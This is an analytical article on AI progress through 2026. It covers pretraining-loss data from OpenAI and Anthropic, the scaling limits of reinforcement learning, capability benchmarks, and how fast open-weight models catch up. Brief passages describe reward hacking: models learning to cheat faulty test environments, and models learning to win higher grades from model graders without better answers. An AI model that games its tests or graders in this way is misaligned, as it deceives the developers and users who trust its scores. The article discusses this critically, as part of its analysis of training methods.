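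Better pretraining may also not be the main reason for Anthropic's progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Both speedups could have the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic began to use later. Outsiders would need the pretraining losses to tell whether pretraining has improved, because a jump in ability can have other causes.

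### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI released the figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a good predictor on a very large dataset. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but wanted developers to use such measurements as a basis for shared safety limits.

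The data cover 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI measured how well each one predicted the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Because the code is private, copies are unlikely to have slipped into the training data from the web. OpenAI reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for loss.

The table lists some of the results. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

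| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The fall from 0.91 to 0.761 applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra typically assigns the actual code about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

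In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the chart that, except in GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

METR measured the change by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes the unreleased model. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

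The choice of rate greatly changes the forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, released models would reach that range in about five to six months at the new rate, or about three to four years at the old one.

### Did GPT-4.5 miss its target?

These figures also allow a rough test of whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number represents about ten times more pretraining compute. With the Chinchilla exponent, a tenfold increase should cut the removable loss by 30%.

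OpenAI has not said what the floor is for loss on its code, but it must be below 0.732, which the unreleased model has reached. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.178 above the floor. Ten times the compute should have cut that loss by at least 0.053, but the actual cut was about 0.034. On this calculation, GPT-4.5 fell short, and the shortfall is larger if the floor is well below 0.732 or if better algorithms should also have reduced the loss.

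The result is shaky because the Chinchilla exponent was measured on different text. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured, the predicted cut would be at least 0.034, which matches the observed cut if the floor is close to 0.732. The comparison may also understate GPT-4.5's improvement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens contained 3% more text on average, each would be harder to predict, and the same model's loss per token would rise by about 0.027, which is most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

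People therefore had some reason to be disappointed with GPT-4.5, but its loss was still clearly lower than that of GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI has since reduced loss by much more than GPT-4.5 did, so whatever limited that model was not permanent.

### How far to trust the break

A change in tokens could also exaggerate the break in 2026 by making the earlier trend look flatter than it was. It could hardly explain the whole fall from about 0.90 to 0.761, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again in a way that made them easier to predict.

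Ord also suggested that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Ord also questioned the choice of code. Developers now train their models on more of it, so a model could become better at predicting code without becoming better at predicting anything else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were closely correlated and predicted the models' ECI scores about equally well, so code seems to be a fair stand-in for text in general. But none of the 19 models came from OpenAI, whose training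 data might have shifted towards code more sharply than other developers' did.

Ability did not start improving faster when loss did, which is harder to explain. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a 5 December note, which had less review than METR's usual reports: models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on the skill and how much on the base model.

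If that is right, progress may have come mainly from later training at first, then mainly from pretraining. Ability kept rising while loss was nearly flat because later training improved. When loss then fell quickly, ability rose at about the same rate, perhaps because later training was contributing less. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation yet, but if it holds, the fall in loss maintained the frontier's usual rate of progress without increasing it.

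### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered with its own data on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it doesn't measure what RL adds. These are some of the values 机器之心 reported.

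| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

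OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models on different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's curve has no three-year pause like OpenAI's, although three consecutive Sonnet models had the same loss. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before.

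How much faster loss is falling depends on whether one counts unreleased models. Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year. Released models account for only about half of that 0.025 drop, as the best of them, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237.

Including the unreleased model makes the comparison uneven, because the earlier points are all released models. In August, when Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.1 had a loss of 0.248, the company already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238. Its earlier internal models were presumably ahead of its released ones too. The safest reading of Anthropic's data is that pretraining has kept improving since 2023 and may have sped up recently.

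Mythos's base model was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so pretraining contributed to the jump in ability. But Mythos is close to the trend Anthropic's models had followed since 2023, so by this measure it was not a sudden breakthrough in pretraining.

### More compute or better methods?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show why loss fell. The cause could be larger training runs, better algorithms and data, or improved returns to compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute now removes a larger share of the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never levelled off, but would still like to see the same models plotted against training compute.

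The scaling law can at least indicate how much faster effective compute must have grown. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, removable loss (the loss above the floor) multiplies by g^−0.155. The floor is unknown, so the table shows results for several values. For the earlier period, the calculation starts from GPT-4's loss of 0.91. For the later period, it starts from about 0.88, where METR's steeper line begins.

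| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 30-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 190-fold |

*Meek Models* assumed that the frontier developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Whatever floor is assumed, the effective compute behind OpenAI's released models grew far more slowly than that before 2026, and more slowly even than the 2.8-fold a year that better algorithms alone should have brought. It is therefore the slow years that need explaining. With a floor of about 0.4, the fall since February 2026 is roughly what the formula predicts for a leading developer. With a higher floor, it looks more like a company catching up on several years at once, as gw suggests. The Chinchilla exponent may not suit OpenAI's code, so the individual figures are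 only illustrations.

McCandlish's figure strongly suggests that Anthropic's gains came largely from better methods. A common estimate is that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by the spring of 2026. Most of that year's Claude models took less than a twenty-fifth of that, or less than five times as much as GPT-4.

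Kaplan draws the same conclusion, according to 机器之心. He credits rapid progress in algorithms for most of the recent improvement in models' abilities, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Anthropic had been arguing for laws that rely less on a 10^26 threshold, so the disclosure also helped its case.

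Outside estimates of algorithmic progress fit this picture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. To find out where such gains come from, Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of published designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a new design didn't need a particular text collection to be useful.

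Together these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is less than the other estimates. One reason may be that the experiments were small, using at most 10^19 operations. Many methods, like the transformer, save more compute in larger runs, as Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). For such methods, one can't divide an improvement exactly between the algorithm and the compute. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

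No published work shows that the returns to compute have improved. Better methods lower the loss for a given amount of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still reduces loss by less than the last. Anthropic's progress seems to come more from methods and data than from larger training runs. OpenAI's acceleration probably comes from both better methods and more compute, but only OpenAI knows how much each contributes.

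If the best models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the final training run is a smaller barrier for open-weight developers than many people assumed. The main barriers are then knowing how to train such a model and having enough compute for the experiments needed to learn how.

### What could flatten the curve next

Training text could still run short. Patel and Han warn that if data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, progress will stall unless synthetic data can extend the supply. Nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and selecting better text from a fixed collection can only help so much. Stricter selection also leaves less text, so the model has to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail, but they didn't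 test it, and the companies that use it publish little about how well it works.

Stanford's AI100 report, also from November 2026, says that scaling is reaching its limits. The falling pretraining losses from OpenAI and Anthropic contradict this if it means that pretraining has stopped improving, but not if it means that each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement or that human text is running out.

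Companies may also slow pretraining deliberately. Pachocki proposes that each developer commit to keeping its models' loss above a certain level until it can understand and monitor them well enough. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Such limits would slow pretraining but not stop progress. In Ivanov's open-weight sample, even at a fixed loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier did.

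Such limits would also make the evidence harder to interpret. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends the pretraining run, since customers don't pay for low loss. If the published curves flatten in 2027, outsiders will have to work out whether the companies ran into a limit, chose to stop at one, or changed what they measured.

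## Do reasoning and agentic training keep the frontier moving?

Reasoning and agentic training have kept the frontier moving since late 2024. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI's models gained about 22 points on a capability index, although their pretraining loss hardly changed. But gains from reinforcement learning level off too, and they do so quickly when the model and the set of problems are fixed. Developers have kept making progress by changing the model, the problems and the length of the reasoning.

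### How right answers lead to long reasoning

Reasoning training usually has several stages. Epoch AI says these typically mix fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL stage needs problems a program can mark, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding task with automatic tests.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly standard version of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 answers to each, with up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. A program gives each answer a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for the same problem. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75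 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A right answer has a larger effect when fewer of the 16 are right.

The model learns to reason without anyone telling it how. Its answers are right more often when it works in small steps, checks a result or abandons a bad approach, so the algorithm strengthens those habits. DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero, which it trained by RL directly from a base model, without any worked examples. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to about ten thousand. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American maths exam for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

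If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every mark equals the average and the algorithm learns nothing from them. Only problems the model solves some of the time are useful, so a developer needs harder problems as the model improves.

RL also gets little information from each token. A full round in this setup can produce 11 million tokens of text but only 768 marks. Pretraining on 11 million tokens would give the model about 11 million corrections, one for each token it predicts. Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Usefulness falls by less than that, because most corrections in pretraining concern details such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while a mark for a correct proof or a working program bears directly on what customers want.

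### How thinking time buys accuracy

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more work on a problem by writing more. It can also read what it has already written and build on intermediate results or notice a mistake. This is why more inference compute improves accuracy, at least once RL has trained the model to use a long answer well.

Users can also pay for several attempts. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and a program can recognise a right answer, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 59% of the time, and at least one of 16 will succeed 97% of the time. Without such a program, users usually take the most common answer. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy from 71.0% to 86.7% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. But this method fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

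RL and inference compute improve performance separately, though they are usually combined. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model outperformed the earlier o1 at the same cost and latency, and improved further when it had longer to think. RL therefore made the model more accurate for a given amount of thinking, and users could then choose to have it think longer.

A developer pays to train a model once, but the developer or its customers pay for inference every time someone uses it. Ten times as much reasoning makes each answer about ten times as expensive. Anyone with a capable open-weight model can also spend more on inference, so a leader can't keep its advantage for long just by using more reasoning per answer.

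### From answers to actions

Agentic training applies the same principle to work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The developer gives the model a description of the bug and access to an isolated computer. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program, called a harness, runs it and adds the output to the text the model can see. The model reads the output and writes the next command. It may do this hundreds of times before it stops, and then automatic tests score the repaired program.

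The algorithm uses that mark to make everything the model wrote along the way more or less likely in future, including its decisions about when to search the files, run a test or start again. OpenAI says it used RL to teach o3 both how and when to use tools. Raschka's summary is that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply what it knows.

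Training gets harder as tasks get longer. A single score has to cover far more text, so training penalizes a sensible early decision in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. An attempt can take hours instead of minutes, and someone has to build each environment (the task, tools and tests). If a test accepts a solution that cheats, it trains the model to cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents with its models.

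### Equal loss, 22 points apart

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the RL stage, and overfeed.news notes in its summary of OpenAI's post that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower it. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come mostly from what happened after pretraining.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures include such a pair, GPT-4o and o3, but OpenAI published only the losses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's December reply, which used its internal version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores in the table.

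| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The scores seem reasonable. Epoch AI gives o3 about 147 on the public index, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 in both versions.

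GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The models with reasoning training gained 15.5 and 22 points without a better base model. Kaplan cites this to argue against a limit on loss alone, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. The three Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The seven-point gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode. But the second model gained three points without such a mode, so reasoning is not the only thing that improves after pretraining.

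For the same reason, we can't attribute the whole 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. The two models also differed in their fine-tuning data, and o3 used much more compute on each answer. Equal loss on OpenAI's code doesn't prove that the base models were identical either. The comparison shows how much a model can gain from later training and inference compute combined.

The effect doesn't seem limited to two companies. In Ivanov's open-weight sample, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The gain at a fixed loss could reflect copying from stronger models as well as better RL. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

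The timing fits reasoning training less well. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about five months after the ECI speedup seems to have begun. A few good models can easily shift the estimated date by some months, but better fine-tuning or data may also have started the acceleration before reasoning training became its main cause.

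### Where a round of RL levels off

The study by Khatri and colleagues is the most detailed public test of whether RL also has diminishing returns. The team, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs with different methods. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The team kept back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

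R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would reach with unlimited training of the same kind. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply R rises.

The fitted value of B for the team's own method, ScaleRL, was about 2, which makes the curve steep. The model achieves half of its possible gain when compute reaches M, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times, and 99% at ten times. Tenfold more RL compute beyond the midpoint therefore achieves 98% of the remaining gain, and more of the same training after that adds almost nothing. By comparison, tenfold more pretraining compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss.

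The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the forecast. In the main comparison of methods, ScaleRL had a ceiling of 61%, with a margin of error of about two points, and several other companies' methods levelled off lower. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so a developer that judged them only by short runs would have chosen a worse method.

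The curve flattens partly because the score has a maximum. The team chose this type of curve over the power law used for pretraining because it fitted the results more reliably. But a ceiling of 61% is far below the maximum score, so the maximum can't explain why training stopped helping there.

The most useful result for the forecast concerns what moved the ceiling.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
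|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Rose from 52% to 61% in one setup |
| Room for about 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | Higher, though progress was slower at first |
| More problems in each round | Higher, though progress was slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher |
| More answers per problem, with the total number of answers fixed | Almost no change |

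The arithmetic fix shows how a technical flaw can look like a limit of the whole approach. The programs that write answers and those that adjust the weights had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which disrupted training. The fix helped the 8-billion-weight model much less once the team had improved the rest of the method.

The larger model was a version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion weights for each token. It surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that a better base model raises the limit on what RL can achieve, so progress in pretraining can bring new gains from RL even after they seem to have run out.

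Researchers also disagree about what sets the ceiling. A Tsinghua University team found in April 2025 that RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. On this view, RL mainly makes a model more likely to use methods it already knows, and pretraining sets the limit. Khatri and colleagues cite contrary evidence from ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. The trained model found solution methods that its base model lacked.

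The distinction matters less to users than to the forecast. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so by the Tsinghua test it can do the problem. But a customer who can't recognise the right answer can't use that ability. Raising the rate from 1% to 60% makes it worth paying for, even if RL taught the model nothing new. The distinction matters to the forecast because RL that only brings out existing abilities can't keep the frontier moving for long without better pretraining.

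The study can't be used to predict when frontier progress will stop, because developers don't repeat one round of training on one set of problems. Each new base model, collection of environments or longer reasoning limit begins a new curve. Frontier progress then resembles the overlapping S-curves of other technologies, and it depends on how soon the next curve begins. Khatri and colleagues left agentic training for future work, so their ceilings may not apply to it.

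### The price of the next tenfold increase

RL could also slow down because it becomes too expensive. The early increases added little to total compute because the RL stage was small. The table holds pretraining compute fixed at 1 and starts RL at 3.75% of that, which was R1-Zero's ratio. The last column uses the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total | Time for the total to grow that much |
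|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | Starting point | Starting point |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3-fold | 2 months |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5-fold | 9 months |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1-fold | 16 months |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one above it. The first increase raises the total cost by a third, but the last multiplies it by eight.

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had to train o1 a few months earlier. In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, projected that if compute for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in about a year. It could then grow only as fast as those runs, which he put at about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

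Part of this happened faster than he expected. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. By then, at least one company had already made most of the cheap increases in RL compute.

Progress in ability had not slowed by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December. Both use extra inference compute. The 7.6-point rise equals about 15 points a year, slightly above the frontier's trend of 14, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still nearly flat. The estimates have margins of two or three points each way, but their ranges don't overlap.

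The 2026 results are harder to interpret because pretraining began to improve again. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March, continuing the rate of about 15 points a year. If RL had kept contributing as much as before, rapidly improving base models should have sped up progress. Progress didn't speed up by this measure, which fits METR's suggestion that later training contributed less in 2026. Three months of scores are too few to be sure, and developers may need time to train new base models fully.

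Ord reached a gloomier conclusion than You in October 2025, using OpenAI's published charts for o1. In those charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. The curve for RL was about half as steep, so the same improvement would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute was worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord combined these ratios and calculated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about a million times more RL compute.

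A developer can't multiply its RL compute by a million if RL already takes half its training budget. Ord therefore expected RL to have already given most of the boost it could give without greatly raising training costs. He also thought much of the recent improvement had come from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every answer.

o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's index, and OpenAI said it had increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use about tenfold. At a rough rate of 6.5 points per tenfold increase, gaining 14 points a year would require about 140 times more compute every year, while fivefold annual growth would bring only 4.5 points. Better methods probably contributed some of the 6.5 points, which would make the gain from compute even smaller.

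So Ord seems to be right that extra compute alone can't sustain the pace. But the pace continued through 2025, so something else must have made up the difference, most likely more varied environments and better training methods. Changes of this kind moved the ceilings in the Khatri study. Ord's ratios come from one model and one maths exam, and they assume the method stays the same. They are a good reason to doubt forecasts based on compute, but they don't set a limit on what developers can achieve by improving the training.

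### How far the frontier has moved

The clearest signs that the frontier is moving come from tests that the best models still often fail. Until recently, METR's time horizon was one of these. It measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take people. METR originally estimated this at about nine minutes for GPT-4o and about an hour and a half for o3, a roughly tenfold difference between two models with nearly the same pretraining loss.

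According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is roughly another tenfold rise in the year after o3, although METR changed some of its tasks and methods in between. The frontier therefore did not stop in 2025. But 16 hours is a lower bound, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so it is unclear from this figure whether the time horizon is now doubling every three months or every six.

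Small improvements in reliability help explain these large gains. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 lasted about five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet. If the chance of error was the same at every step, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet got 99.95% right. A developer that cut its model's error rate by a fifth each year would lengthen the tasks the model could handle by 25% a year.

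The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is closer to a test of paid work. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

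When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which would be about 99 projects. It reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out only a couple of months earlier.

On this test, the frontier was moving as fast at the end of 2026 as at any time before, though the best model still failed more than half of the projects. Part of the acceleration comes from how projects are marked. A project fails if any important part is poor, so a model that improves steadily at each part can score near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, although its pretraining loss was only slightly lower. Agentic training and the high effort setting may also account for some of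 the difference.

Models soon saturate tests that still have room for higher scores. *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce research results. In 2024 the models succeeded about 20% of the time, and 15 months later they had saturated it. Models could also saturate the Remote Labor Index within a year or two, and its scores would then stop showing whether the frontier was still moving.

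### Work that a program can't check

If RL needs answers that a program can check, progress may be concentrated in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated, but it warns that its measures rely heavily on these two fields, which are natural targets for RL, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 has the same weakness. Capability indices combine benchmarks that mostly consist of questions with definite answers. GPT-4.5, which many users liked for its writing, scored 12 points below o3. The gap might have been smaller on an index that gave more weight to good prose.

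Khatri and colleagues found a related problem within mathematics. When they trained on fewer problems per round, the model kept improving on held-out problems of the same kind as its training set but stopped improving on other tests. Larger rounds avoided this, and the full method did improve scores on AIME. Still, RL curves should be read with caution, because they can keep rising after the model has stopped learning anything that transfers.

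But checkable answers don't explain everything. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is an automatically marked programming test. People judge the work in the Remote Labor Index, which includes plenty of design and animation, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. That would be hard to explain if RL taught models only to pass automatic tests.

Freelance projects are still easier to judge than much other work, because they come with a written brief and end with files that a client can inspect. It may take years to find out whether a research plan or a company's strategy was good. Designing AI evaluations is closer to that kind of work, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

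Developers are trying to widen the range of work they can grade. One method is to have another model grade answers against a list of criteria. Khatri and colleagues mention model graders as a way to spend more compute on RL. This can work when judging an answer is easier than producing it, as it often is with an essay or a diagram. But the model being trained may learn to get higher grades without giving better answers. If an essay that sounds authoritative gets a higher grade than one that is right, more RL will make the model more convincing without making it more accurate.

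## How quickly do open models copy each new training method?

Open-weight developers took about 17 months to match the first leading model of the early scaling era, 8.5 months in the reasoning era and about five in the agentic era. But closed developers now release models much more often. In each era, they had released an average of two or three newer models by the time an open-weight model matched the first. Open-weight developers may therefore be no closer to the frontier when the gap is measured in releases instead of months.

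### How the study measures catching up

The figures in months come from the August 2026 study by Cloutier and colleagues. Because benchmarks saturate, the study uses different tests for each era. The tests for early scaling are school maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and MMLU-Pro. The reasoning tests include AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions. The agentic tests cover software engineering, web research and other office work.

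On each benchmark, the era's best result counts as 100 and every other model gets a proportional score. If the best model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a model that answers 60% correctly scores 75. A model's composite score is the plain average of its scores across the era's benchmarks. The lag is the time from when a closed developer releases the era's first leading model until an open-weight model matches or exceeds its composite score.

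In the early scaling period, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, an initial gap of 35.8 points. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 started only 12.1 points behind its closed counterpart. Both open models came out about four and a half months after their closed counterparts, so R1 did not have more time to catch up. The two gaps come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

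| Era | First closed leader | Open-weight model that caught it | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview | R1-0528, an update of R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The agentic era has two starting models because Opus 4.5 was the more reliable agent in daily use, while GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to close the gap halves with each era.

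### How followers catch up

Developers behind the frontier can read published research, work out a method from what a product does, train on a stronger model's outputs, or hire people who know how the leaders work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much each helps a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

A product can prove that something is possible even when its maker publishes little about it. Other developers can then concentrate on that goal without worrying that it might be unachievable. Epoch AI gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team built within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, and its program was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%.

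Training on a stronger model's outputs, usually called distillation, is more direct. The follower sends the stronger model many problems and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Far fewer can be enough. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to train smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME after this training, against 79.8% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9%.

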